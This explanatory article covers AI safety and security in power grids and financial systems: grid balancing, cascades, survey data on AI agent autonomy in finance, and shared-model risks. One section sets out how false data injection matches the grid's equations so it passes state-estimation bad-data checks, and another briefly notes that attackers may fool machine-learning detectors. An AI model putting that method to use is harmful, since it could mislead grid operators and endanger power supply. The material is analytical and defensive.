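# Safety and Security of AI in Power Grids and Financial Systems

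## How power grids and financial markets stay stable, and where AI enters them

The safety and security of AI in power grids and financial systems involves engineering, computer security and financial regulation. Most other services depend on these two networks, and a local fault in either can spread within seconds or minutes. Grid companies, banks and traders automated much of their work decades ago, mostly with fixed rules written by engineers. They are now adding machine learning, which is software that takes its behaviour from patterns in data, and AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal and have some freedom in choosing them. Safety covers accidental harm, and security covers deliberate harm. Both depend on how the networks stay stable, with or without AI.

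### How a grid keeps its balance

A power grid carries electricity from generators to customers over high-voltage transmission lines and then lower-voltage local ones. The wires store nothing, so generators and batteries have to supply power at the moment customers use it. Operators also cannot cheaply control the route the power takes, because current spreads over every available path, with more flowing where impedance is lower. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official inquiry into the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Ontario, gives these two facts as the reasons running a grid is hard. When a line goes out of service, its load shifts immediately to other lines, whether or not they have the capacity to carry it.

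Nearly all grids use alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. The number of full cycles per second is the frequency, which is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. Within one connected system, the large generators all turn in step. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the continent's reliability standards, and its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) compares these generators to a single machine whose speed is the frequency. The generators slow and frequency falls when customers draw more power than is supplied, and frequency rises when they draw less. According to NESO's *What is frequency?*, Britain's system operator must keep frequency within 0.5 hertz of 50 and aims to keep it within 0.2.

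When a large power station trips, or disconnects automatically, the grid's frequency starts to fall. For the first few seconds, inertia does the most to limit the fall, as the heavy rotors of the remaining generators slow down and release some of their kinetic energy into the network. Engineers measure inertia as H, the number of seconds for which that stored energy could supply the machines' full rated output. Frequency initially falls at a rate of about f × ΔP ÷ 2H, where f is the normal frequency and ΔP is the lost power as a share of the machines' total rating. On a 60-hertz system with an H of 4 seconds, losing 5 per cent means a fall of 0.375 hertz a second, far too fast for a person to correct. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through power electronics and do not provide this inertia, though their controls can imitate it with varying success.

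Other controls then take over in order of speed. Governors, which work like a car's cruise control, raise the output of individual generators within seconds, and Britain also buys a service that responds within half a second. These stop the fall, but a central program called automatic generation control is needed to bring frequency back to normal over the next one to ten minutes. Operators also call up reserves that can run for hours. If frequency keeps falling, relays cut off blocks of customers to keep power on for the rest, a step called load shedding.

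Automatic generation control works from one number, the area control error. Without its minor corrections, NERC gives it as:

ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is a negative number that expresses, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, how much the area must help when frequency deviates from its target. In NERC's example, an area with a B of −50 has bought 300 megawatts and is drawing 310, while frequency is 60.01 hertz. The error is −10 + 5 = −5 megawatts, so the area should generate 5 megawatts more. If a false meter reading shows an inflow of 290 megawatts, the formula gives +15, and the software lowers generation when it should raise it. This calculation involves no AI, and the controller is working as designed, but on bad data.

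Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure on the lines, is a separate and more local problem. It depends on reactive power, the part of the supply that sustains the magnetic fields in motors and transformers. Under heavy load, reactive power travels only short distances, so a region that lacks it cannot import much. Voltage can collapse if it falls too low, and current can arc across insulation if it rises too high. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal had many interacting causes, including gaps in voltage and reactive power control, according to an expert panel's report published by the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E, 2026).

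### What the control room does, and what it leaves to relays

Operators monitor the grid through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects readings from substations every few seconds and sends back commands, such as opening a switch. SCADA is part of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to office systems for email and billing. SCADA readings are incomplete and sometimes wrong, so a program called a state estimator fits them to a mathematical model of the network to infer the voltages and power flows throughout it. Contingency analysis then simulates the loss of lines and generators in that model, typically one at a time, to check whether anything else would overload.

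That last calculation serves the N-1 rule, under which a grid must stay within its limits after losing any single component. Operators meet the rule by loading lines below what they could carry and keeping spare generation ready. NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?* explains that Britain's required reserve equals the largest single source feeding the system at the time. The rule applies again after each failure, and the North American policy of 2003 gave operators at most 30 minutes to return to a state that could survive the next loss. In a few places, operators prepare for two losses at once, for example where one lightning strike could take out two lines that share a tower. Shared software can also cause simultaneous losses, but a list of lines and generators will not show that ten thousand batteries run the same program.

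Short circuits must be disconnected faster than control-room operators can react, so grids use protective relays. These compare current and voltage with preset thresholds and usually trip a circuit breaker, a switch that disconnects equipment, within a few cycles of the fault, as IEEE's *Power system relaying* describes. Each relay protects its own piece of equipment, and its settings account for the whole grid only if engineers design them to. On August 14, 2003, a relay disconnected Sammis-Star, an overloaded Ohio line with no fault, because the combination of high current and low voltage resembled a more distant short circuit. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the relay had worked as designed. The load moved to other lines, more relays tripped, and about seven minutes later tens of millions of people had no power. This was a cascade, a chain of failures in which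 each one overloads or triggers the next.

### How markets and payments keep going

In a market, changes in price balance supply and demand. Traders on an exchange send orders that state a quantity and usually a limit price. The exchange's computer keeps unfilled orders in an order book and matches each new order with the best one on the other side. Suppose buyers are waiting for 1,000 shares at $10.00, another 1,000 at $9.99 and 1,000 more at $9.95. Someone who sells 3,000 shares at once fills all of these orders, gets $9.98 on average and leaves the last price at $9.95. Liquidity is how easily someone can sell quickly without moving the price much, and here it consists only of those waiting orders. Many of them come from market makers, firms that quote prices to buy and to sell all day and earn the difference. They can cancel their orders in milliseconds, and often do when prices jump,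 so liquidity tends to be lowest when most people need it.

Leverage, the use of borrowed money to hold more assets, turns a fall in prices into more selling. A fund with $10 million of its own and $90 million of loans holds assets worth ten times its capital. If prices drop 5 per cent, it has $95 million of assets and $5 million of capital, so its assets are now 19 times its capital. To get back to ten times, it must sell $45 million of assets. If many funds do this together, their sales lower prices further and force others to sell. Economists call this a fire sale.

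How fast that happens depends largely on margin, the collateral that a trader posts against possible losses. When a position loses value or prices become more volatile, the trader has to post more, often the same day, or the broker closes the position. In much of the trade in shares, futures and other derivatives, a clearing house also stands between the two sides, buying from the seller and selling to the buyer. If one party defaults, the other still gets its money, first from the defaulter's margin and, if that runs out, from funds that the clearing house and its members have set aside. This helps keep one bankruptcy from causing another. It also means that the clearing house itself cannot be allowed to fail, and that it demands cash from its members when cash is scarce.

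Payments also depend on a few shared systems. Banks settle large sums through accounts at the central bank, over systems such as Fedwire in the United States and T2 in the euro area, and send instructions for many cross-border payments over a single messaging network, Swift. There are few payment networks because each is of little use unless both parties are on it. Banks also rely on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones, so an outage at one large participant can leave others short of funds within hours. Regulators call an outside supplier, such as a cloud company, a critical third party if its failure would disrupt many institutions at once.

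### Where AI comes in

AI's most established use in power grids is forecasting. Control rooms need to know demand minutes, hours and days ahead. They also need to know supply, but NESO has to estimate the output of solar panels and small wind farms on local networks because it cannot monitor them directly. *AI for the Grid*, a survey by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes models that predict demand for single neighbourhoods or even buildings, and others that use weather forecasts to predict solar and wind output. Operators can use these predictions to decide which power stations to run and how much reserve to hold. Other models detect signs of faults in noisy sensor data, or use local wind and temperature to estimate how much current a line can safely carry at a given hour. Replacing a line's fixed, cautious limit with this changing estimate removes some of the safety margin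 that operators used to keep.

AI also controls equipment directly, mostly large numbers of small devices. A virtual power plant is software that coordinates thousands of home batteries, car chargers and thermostats so that together they act like a generator. CSIS cites a US government projection that such plants could meet 10 to 20 per cent of peak demand by 2030. RAND, another research institute, modelled a very cold week in Europe in which AI adjusted the heating of commercial and industrial buildings. In the simulation, energy reserves more than doubled and average costs fell by around 10 per cent. This gives an idea of how much the effects of many small devices can add up, including the effects of mistakes.

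In finance, trading firms use machine learning to predict short-term price moves and to decide how to split large orders. Lenders use it to estimate who will repay, and card companies use it to score each payment for fraud while the customer waits. Banks use it in risk models, which estimate how much a portfolio could lose and so influence how much they may hold, and in payment operations, where it checks transactions against sanctions lists. Their programmers also write code with AI assistants, which can introduce faults into a payment system even though they don't run inside it. Generative AI, which produces text or code, appeared to have only limited use in critical functions as of *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities.

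Such lists can obscure two distinctions. One is between advice and control. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring a system's autonomy partly by its commitment authority (what it may do without anyone's approval) and its override structure (who can stop it and how). By that measure, a fraud filter that blocks payments has more authority than a forecast on an operator's screen. A model that supplies line limits officially only gives advice, but if the scheduling software reads its output every few minutes and nobody checks the number, the model in effect controls how much power flows down the line.

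The other distinction is between machine learning and older automation. An engineer can read a relay's settings and work out beforehand what will trip it, and a trader can do the same with an instruction to sell if the price falls below $9. Readable rules can still combine to cause a disaster, as Sammis-Star shows. A learned model, by contrast, has no such rules to read. Its developers can test it on as many cases as they like, but they largely have to infer how it will behave in conditions unlike its training data, and emergencies are rare in that data. An accident with a trading algorithm or an automatic relay is therefore good evidence of how fast harm can spread, but much weaker evidence of how often AI will cause it.

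### Four routes to harm

AI can do damage in these networks in four ways, which may occur together:

- An AI system errs. A demand forecast misses a cold snap, or a trading model misreads a data glitch as news.
- Someone attacks an AI system or feeds it false data, as with the meter reading above.
- An attacker uses AI, for example to find a flaw in a utility's software or to imitate a bank executive's voice. The victim need not use any AI at all.
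- Many organisations depend on the same AI or supplier. One outage then stops all of them, or one error appears everywhere in the same minute.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024) announced a summary report with a very similar scheme. Its categories are unintentional failures of AI, adversarial attacks on AI, hostile applications of AI, and compromise of the AI software supply chain. The main difference is in the last category, by which the department means tampering with a component on its way to the user. Shared dependence is broader because it doesn't require tampering. For example, if the makers of many home batteries all license one price-forecasting model, the batteries may start charging together even though each is doing what its owner wants.

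The Financial Stability Board groups these risks differently from the list above. Its "model risk, data quality and governance" category corresponds to AI that errs, and "cyber risks" covers attacks both on AI and with it. The board splits shared dependence, which the list treats as one problem, into reliance on a few suppliers and correlation between markets. This distinction is useful because two funds with no supplier in common can build their models separately, train them on the same price history and end up selling at the same moment. Economists call it herding when many actors make the same move because they copy one another or respond alike to one signal. Model monoculture, the reliance of many organisations on the same or closely similar models, is one cause of herding.

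Operators and regulators want assurance against all of these, meaning evidence and argument, open to inspection, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Dai and colleagues say this evidence must show that the system's actions are feasible, that it can cope when conditions change, that people can detect its failures and recover from them, and that there are records to audit afterwards. They apply these requirements to the system in operation, including its monitors and human supervisors, and argue that a good model is not proof of safe operation. They also distinguish constraints on meaning from constraints on structure. A chatbot that breaks a style rule gives a worse answer, but a grid cannot carry out a generation schedule that exceeds a line's limit. They offer a conceptual framework rather than results, and its hardest requirement is evidence about rare events, because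 a model that has run for a year without trouble may not have met a serious disturbance.

### What a market can do that a grid cannot

Stock exchanges and other trading venues can use a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading after a large price move and gives people time to find out whether news or a broken program caused it. Exchanges can also cancel some trades made at plainly mistaken prices, and a central bank can create money and lend it to banks that are sound but short of cash. These remedies have limits, because the foreign exchange market has no single exchange to halt, margin calls fall due even while trading is shut, and a settled payment is usually final. Fear also spreads in finance without any physical link. Depositors may rush to withdraw their money from a healthy bank because of a rumour or a fake video.

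A grid cannot be paused. Operators can disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid, but supply and demand on what remains must balance at every instant, and a loan cannot replace missing generation. Mistakes can also cause physical damage. Large swings in frequency cause vibrations that damage turbine blades, and overloaded lines stretch, sag into trees and start fires. After a complete blackout, operators begin with the few generators that can start without outside power, then gradually add lines, customers and other power stations, matching supply to demand at each step. This takes hours or days if the equipment is intact, but replacing a large transformer that has burned out can take more than a year.

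## How much authority AI has today: surveys and audits

In July 2026 Britain's two main financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), surveyed firms on their use of AI, including how far their AI agents may act alone. They published the answers on 26 October in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The 196 respondents included banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full version, which had detailed questions about agents. A news article, DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), gives these results for the 105:

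| Level of authority | What the agent may do | Firms with such agents |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Recommends, while a person decides and acts | 80% |
| Action within rules | Carries out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Conditional autonomy | Acts alone, but needs human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Broad autonomy | Starts and carries out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

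A firm with several agents can appear in more than one row, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. They correspond to about 84, 48, 23 and 2 firms. Another 14 per cent planned to introduce agents within a year.

The levels describe what an agent may do without asking, not how much its actions matter. An agent that renames files within set rules and one that moves money within set rules both belong in the second row. The line between the second and third rows is unclear. If an agent can pay invoices under £10,000 but must ask about larger ones, a firm could reasonably put it in either row.

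Most of these agents seem to do office work. Firms most often deployed them for general productivity and for writing code. About 16 per cent of firms used them for automated messages to customers, and 34 per cent either did so or planned to. No more than 9 per cent expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers within the coming year.

Some of the largest trading firms are just as cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Financial Times. Trading firms do use machine learning to predict prices, so presumably a person, or a rule that a person wrote, still decides what to buy and sell.

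The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, came to a similar view in November. It considers the use of agents to be limited so far in systemically important functions, such as large payment systems, whose failure would disrupt many institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee is more concerned about the future. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), it noted that agents had become more sophisticated since July, and that recent incidents had illustrated how hard they are to control, both singly and in groups. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, has also said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need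 New Rules*.

Firms were reporting on the agents they deploy, but customers can also use their own. Some institutions have already restricted third parties' automated access to customer accounts, according to Business Quarter, and the committee is concerned that widespread use of agents could make deposits move faster. If many savers told software to keep their money wherever interest rates were best, a bank could lose deposits within hours even if it had given AI no authority.

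### How well firms can check the advice

In the first row of the table, a person makes the decision. The protection this gives depends on how well that person can tell a bad recommendation from a good one, and the same survey gives some reason to doubt that they can. Outside suppliers provided 39 per cent of the AI systems that firms reported, and 53 per cent of those they rated highly material, up from 35 per cent two years earlier. Only 24 per cent of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, according to 凤凰网.

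The law-firm briefing Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that, for the highly material ones, 81 per cent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A supplier's assurance is weak unless the firm can inspect the evidence behind it. Nearly all firms that answered the full survey had company-wide AI policies, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

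Many firms also use the same suppliers. The three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79 per cent of the relationships firms reported, and the three largest sellers of access to AI models accounted for 54 per cent, according to another law-firm summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Firms classed many of the cloud relationships as highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

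### Why the surveys disagree

Six months before the British results, a worldwide survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), gave a much lower figure of 52 per cent for the share of financial firms with agentic AI, another name for AI agents. The university's summary, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), says only that these firms were "already experimenting" with it. News reports often describe them as users, and Banking Exchange wrote that they were "already using" agentic AI. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* reports that about 21 per cent of firms had gone beyond the pilot stage and suggests that most of these were financial technology companies with specialised products.

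The gap is therefore larger than it first appears, with 80 per cent of British respondents having deployed agents and about 21 per cent of firms worldwide having moved past trials. Timing and geography may explain some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from how the surveys define an agent. The British figure includes agents that only make recommendations, and coding assistants are among the most common types. A firm whose programmers use a coding assistant could count as having deployed agents in the British survey, while another survey might record it as experimenting or leave it out.

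In Hong Kong, 13 per cent of financial institutions used agentic AI and 56 per cent planned to, according to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*, which covers research from January to July 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit organisation, reported in June that 62 per cent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 per cent of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That makes about 58 per cent of all the firms surveyed. This is far higher than Britain's 2 per cent, but "autonomy" may include the rule-bound actions that 46 per cent of the British firms allow.

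The previous British survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also reported 2 per cent for full autonomy, but as a share of AI uses rather than of firms, so comparing the two figures cannot show whether autonomy has grown. The rise in firms using any AI, from 75 per cent in 2024 to 86 per cent in 2026, is also uncertain, because the regulators changed some of the questions and different firms replied.

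The respondents also do not represent the whole industry. Berchem (2026) wrote in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, while the survey was open, that all firms were encouraged to complete it. Firms with an AI programme may have been more likely to respond, which would make adoption look higher than it is. Firms answering their own regulator also have a reason to describe their agents as well supervised. These biases could push the 80 per cent figure up and the 2 per cent figure down, though nobody has measured either bias.

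Counting firms also gives a small lender the same weight as a global bank. According to Lewis Silkin, the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43 per cent of all reported systems and 62 per cent of the highly material ones. The percentage alone does not show whether the two or so firms with broadly autonomous agents are among those ten, which matters a great deal for the financial system.

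### What financial supervisors do not yet measure

Many national authorities know less than the British ones. When the Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025, it received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on AI adoption, usually through surveys, but most of these efforts were voluntary for firms and had no regular schedule. Some authorities used the definition of AI in the EU's AI Act or a similar one from the OECD, others had written their own, and a few had none. Just over half of the supervisors that collected data published any totals.

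The authorities knew much more about who used AI than about what could go wrong. Many recorded cyber incidents but had trouble identifying those that involved AI. Few collected anything on whether AI was making firms trade alike, and some of those only asked firms to rank this herding against other risks. A firm can describe what its own model does but usually cannot see whether its competitors' models do the same.

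Suppose thirty funds take advice from one model and their managers nearly always follow it. All thirty would report using AI for decision support, the lowest level of authority, yet they could all start selling in the same minute. To detect this, a supervisor would have to compare the funds' trades, or at least know which model each one used. By contrast, an agent that orders office supplies without asking anyone has broad autonomy but can do little harm outside the firm.

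The Financial Stability Board proposes indicators to fill such gaps. Some measure a risk directly and others are proxies. Authorities could gather them from surveys, supervisors' meetings with firms, public sources and data vendors. For AI suppliers, the indicators cover how critical a service is, how concentrated its market is, how easily a firm could switch and how much the wider system relies on it. Britain's survey already covers parts of this list. The board concedes that matching indicators to particular vulnerabilities remains difficult, and trading patterns are among the hardest to monitor because little data is available.

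### AI inside utilities' protected networks

The evidence on electricity includes fewer numbers, but some of it comes from inspectors rather than the companies themselves. Staff at FERC, the US federal energy regulator, audit power companies against mandatory cyber-security rules. Between October 2025 and September 2026, they audited several companies with help from NERC and its regional bodies, and on 13 October they published three lessons. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, an analysis by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that most of the companies' security measures met the rules.

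In the third lesson, auditors found that AI tools are increasingly embedded in the networks that the rules protect. Companies generally kept these tools under control but varied in how they handled the tools' access to grid computers and to sensitive information about those computers. The lesson's title calls the tools "super intelligence", but the finding is about their access, not unusual ability.

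The finding therefore doesn't show how much authority the tools have, since "embedded" could describe both a program that searches maintenance manuals and one that can open a breaker. Access rules also address security more than safety. A company can restrict a forecasting tool to the right employees and still get a bad forecast from it on the coldest night of the year. The audits are confidential and cover only a handful of the well over a thousand companies on NERC's register. "Increasingly embedded" is good evidence that the tools have reached protected networks, but it can't be used to estimate how many utilities have them.

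The other two lessons show how an inventory can miss control over a grid, though neither concerns AI. In some cases, affiliates or outside companies monitored and controlled several operators' power plants from a single point. Together the plants were large enough to fall under stricter rules, but each operator had considered only its own share and rated itself low impact. Auditors also found new solar, wind or battery plants running commercially before their owners had registered with NERC or assessed the plants' computer systems, and one company went more than a year before registering. In the same way, an inventory could miss a supplier whose AI ran equipment for many small plants.

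An AI tool can also gain authority after an inspection. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* interprets all three lessons as cases where equipment or software could do more than earlier reviews had assessed. It raises the question of which updates to an AI tool should require its approval to be reviewed again. For example, a utility might approve an assistant that only searches documents, and the supplier might later add a feature that sends commands.

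Publicly described AI tools for control rooms mostly advise staff. In 2024 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory presented eGridGPT, a research prototype in which a language model suggests actions to grid operators. Software tests the suggestions on a simulated copy of the grid, and a human operator decides what to do. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a pilot of Genie, a generative AI product from the company OATI, to help staff process reports of equipment outages. An error in either tool could mislead an operator, but it would affect the grid only if a person acted on it.

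AI has more freedom to act at the edges of the grid, where private companies run their own equipment. Tesla's Autobidder software, for instance, forecasts electricity prices, offers the output of large batteries for sale and controls when they charge and discharge, without a person approving each step. The grid operator sees the offers and the resulting power flows, but not the forecasts behind them.

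## How a fault spreads through a power grid: models and calculations

In a cascade on a power grid, one failure can cause the next through the frequency that all the generators share, through power that shifts onto other lines, or through wrong readings that mislead the control room. All of this can happen without AI, and engineers worked out much of the theory before utilities adopted machine learning. But AI can start a cascade or make many devices take part in it at once.

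### Imbalance

Inertia limits how fast frequency falls after a grid loses generation. The earlier formula for the initial fall used H, but it is simpler here to use E, the energy stored in all the spinning machines, in megawatt-seconds. E is H multiplied by the machines' total rating. With a normal frequency of f₀ and a loss of ΔP megawatts:

initial rate of frequency change = f₀ × ΔP ÷ (2E)

The formula works in both directions, so frequency rises if a large consumer such as a data centre suddenly disconnects.

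Suppose a 50-hertz grid loses 1,500 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If E, the kinetic energy stored in the grid's rotating machines, is 1,200,000 megawatt-seconds, as it might be on a very large interconnected grid, frequency starts to fall by about 0.03 hertz a second. If E is only 90,000 megawatt-seconds, frequency starts to fall by about 0.42 hertz a second. Britain's automatic load shedding begins at 48.8 hertz. If nothing slowed the fall, the large grid would reach that level in 38 seconds and the small one in less than 3.

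In practice, reserves respond and some equipment draws less power as frequency drops. ENTSO-E's *Requirements for minimum inertia in the Nordic power system* (2025) shows both effects slowing the fall, so the formula gives only the initial rate of decline. How low the frequency falls depends on how soon the reserves respond, and low inertia gives them less time.

Britain is moving towards lower inertia because it is cheaper. In May 2026 the energy regulator let the system operator, NESO, cut the minimum inertia it maintains from 120,000 to 102,000 megawatt-seconds, according to Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026). After a 1,500-megawatt loss, frequency would initially fall at 0.37 hertz a second instead of 0.31. NESO will also buy another 200 megawatts of a fast service that batteries can provide. It calculates that frequency should then drop below 49.2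 hertz once in 23 years, compared with once in 7.3 years before. But Ofgem also describes the extra service as keeping protection at the same level as under the old minimum, which would mean no improvement.

Ofgem had turned the plan down in December 2025 and asked for better evidence. Keith Bell, an engineer at the University of Strathclyde, reviewed the plan for the regulator. Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, agreed that batteries can replace some inertia, because any store of energy will do if it is large enough and fast enough. But a spinning machine gives up energy as soon as it slows, while a battery's controller has to measure the change first, and an empty battery can't help.

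An imbalance becomes a cascade when the fall in frequency disconnects more generation. Many small generators have loss-of-mains relays, which switch them off if their local network separates from the grid. These relays detect separation partly by a rapid change in frequency, but a large power station tripping elsewhere can cause the same change. If the relays wrongly disconnect another 500 megawatts on the low-inertia grid above, the shortfall grows to 2,000 megawatts and the rate of fall to 0.56 hertz a second, which may disconnect still more generators.

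### Overload

Three identical parallel lines supply a city. Each is rated for 100 megawatts and carries 70. When one trips, its 70 megawatts divide equally between the other two, which now carry 105 each. If relays disconnect every line that exceeds its rating, both trip, and the city loses all 210 megawatts. The grid violated the N-1 rule before anything failed, even though every line was well within its limit. To meet the rule, operators would have had to limit the total to 200 megawatts, or about 67 per line.

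The example overstates the danger in one respect, because an overhead line heats up gradually and can often carry more than its continuous rating for a while. Bell describes a line with a separate 20-minute rating. If operators reduce the flow to the continuous rating within that time, nothing else needs to trip.

On a real grid, the lines differ and power has many routes. Modellers often start with a calculation called DC power flow, which is used for alternating-current grids despite its name. It treats the grid as a set of linear equations and ignores voltage changes and reactive power. Modellers can use it to calculate the line outage distribution factor, the share of a lost line's flow that moves to another line. In the example, each factor is one half, so the new flow is 70 + ½ × 70 = 105. On a real grid, a line next to the fault might take most of the flow and a distant one almost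 none.

A cascade simulation repeats this calculation. The version in *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (2025) goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose the initial outages and remove those lines.
2. Check whether the grid has split into islands, which are separate sections with no connection between them.
3. Balance generation and demand within each island.
4. Calculate the flow on every remaining line.
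5. Stop if no line is overloaded. Otherwise continue with the next outages.

*Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems Using a Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) applied a similar method to a standard test network with 10 generators and 46 lines. How deep a cascade went depended on which outage started it, and the loss of supply also depended on the path the cascade took. This is a reason not to rank lines only by the power they carry.

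*A study of cascading failures in real and synthetic power grid topologies* (2016) found that every cascade leading to a large blackout had an early phase in which few lines failed and the damage stayed local. The large cascades stopped once the network had broken into small islands. Such models usually measure a cascade in steps instead of seconds, so they can't show whether the early phase would last long enough for anyone to intervene.

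Engineers need dynamic models to work out the timing of failures. These models calculate frequency, voltage and generator motion in small time steps, and simulate equipment tripping when a relay's threshold has been crossed for long enough. Dai, Preece and Panteli (2022), in *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems*, argue that grids with little inertia need dynamic models because simpler ones assume the grid settles between failures. However, dynamic models take far more computing and need data about generators and controls that researchers often can't get.

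Even a more detailed model may not give one right answer. In a fast cascade, several relays may be close to tripping at the same moment, and a small timing error in one can change which trips first and how the rest of the cascade unfolds. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (2025) therefore simulates each case with two sets of protection settings. If the cascade's path might differ, it runs the case many more times with random settings and reports the likely outcomes.

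Overvoltage can also cause a cascade, even when no line is overloaded. Some power plants hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power. If voltage gets too high, a relay disconnects a plant to protect it, the plant stops absorbing, and voltage rises further at nearby plants. A DC model would not show this kind of cascade. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) simulated such cascades on several test networks. In the worst case on a network modelled on Britain's, 17 plants tripped. Without the overvoltage relays, only one plant would have reached the voltage at which they act, so the relays caused nearly all of the spread. Delaying them by 0.2 seconds cut the number of trips from 17 to 6, but made little difference on the other networks.

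### False information

A control room can also make a safe grid unsafe, or fail to notice that it is unsafe, because its picture of the grid is wrong. State estimation produces that picture. In its linear form, it assumes that

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of meter readings, x is the unknown state of the grid (in this version, the voltage angles at each point, which determine the flows), H describes how the network links the two, and e is the measurement error. There are more readings than unknowns, so they never agree perfectly. The program finds the state that fits them best, giving more weight to the more accurate meters.

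The program then calculates what each meter should have shown in that state and compares this with the actual reading. If the overall difference, called the residual, exceeds a threshold, the program flags a possible bad reading. For example, if 100 megawatts flow into a junction and the meters on its two outgoing lines show 60 and 70, the outgoing total is 130, so at least one reading must be wrong. Engineers set the threshold according to how many false alarms they will accept from ordinary measurement noise.

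The check can test only whether the readings agree with one another and with the grid's equations, not whether they are true. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that false measurements consistent with the equations can change the estimated state without increasing the residual, so the check passes. In the three-line example, suppose false data made each line appear to carry 60 megawatts when it carried 70. Contingency analysis would predict 90 megawatts on each remaining line after an outage, and operators would see no reason to act.

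The result is mathematically sound, but it does not make such attacks easy. In a longer version under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that an attacker would need to know the grid's current configuration, which changes often, and alter readings from protected sites. They also note that experienced operators might notice something odd. Their analysis uses the linear model, which becomes less accurate on large grids.

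The same mathematics suggests that a utility can defend the grid by protecting every meter in a set just large enough to determine the whole state. Any false reading elsewhere must then disagree with the protected meters. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) cites a proof that protecting such a set, called basic measurements, is necessary and sufficient to rule out undetectable false data. Securing all these meters may take a long time, and doing it in a random order can leave much of the grid's estimated state exposed in the meantime.

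Grid data can be wrong even without an attack. Bell reports that 2.8 per cent of the power-flow meters on Britain's transmission network send NESO readings with the wrong sign, so that power flowing one way appears to flow the other. State estimation presumably found these errors, and software could correct them. But Bell warns that a wrong estimate can make NESO spend more than it needs to, or break its security rules without knowing it.

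### Where AI enters these chains

A forecasting model that many companies share can create an imbalance. Suppose ten electricity suppliers each buy power using a demand forecast that is typically wrong by 150 megawatts. If their errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the total will typically be wrong by 150 × √10, or about 470 megawatts. If all ten use the same model and it underestimates demand on a cold evening by 150 megawatts for each, the total error is 1,500 megawatts.

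That forecast error equals the loss of the nuclear reactor above, but it usually builds up over minutes or hours, so operators have time to call on slower reserves. The greater danger is that a power station trips after they have used up those reserves to cover the error.

A learned controller can cause an overload if conditions differ from its training data. For example, a controller trained only with all three lines in service would treat a total of 210 megawatts as normal, even when one line is out for maintenance and that total overloads the other two. An engineer would probably include that case in training, but can't list every unusual combination of outages, weather and demand. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai and colleagues argue that standard training for generative AI makes this worse, because it rewards accuracy in typical cases and smooths over rare ones.

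Training an agent in a simulator helps only to the extent that the simulator is accurate. *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* adds a learned agent to the cascade loop above, where it acts before the next overload check. The paper notes that all such models make assumptions about how failures spread. An agent trained in a model without voltages, for example, would never encounter the overvoltage chain described in *The Iberian Blackout* during training.

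AI can also supply the false information. If a model that estimates line limits from the weather gives 110 megawatts on a hot, still day when the true limit is 100, the three-line grid appears to meet the N-1 rule, because 105 is less than 110. The residual check would not catch this error, because it compares meter readings and a line's limit is not a reading. Machine learning can help detect false data, but attackers may be able to fool the detector. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), an IEEE task force report, has a chapter on attacks on machine learning in power systems, including attacks on models that look for false data.

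### Many devices, one signal

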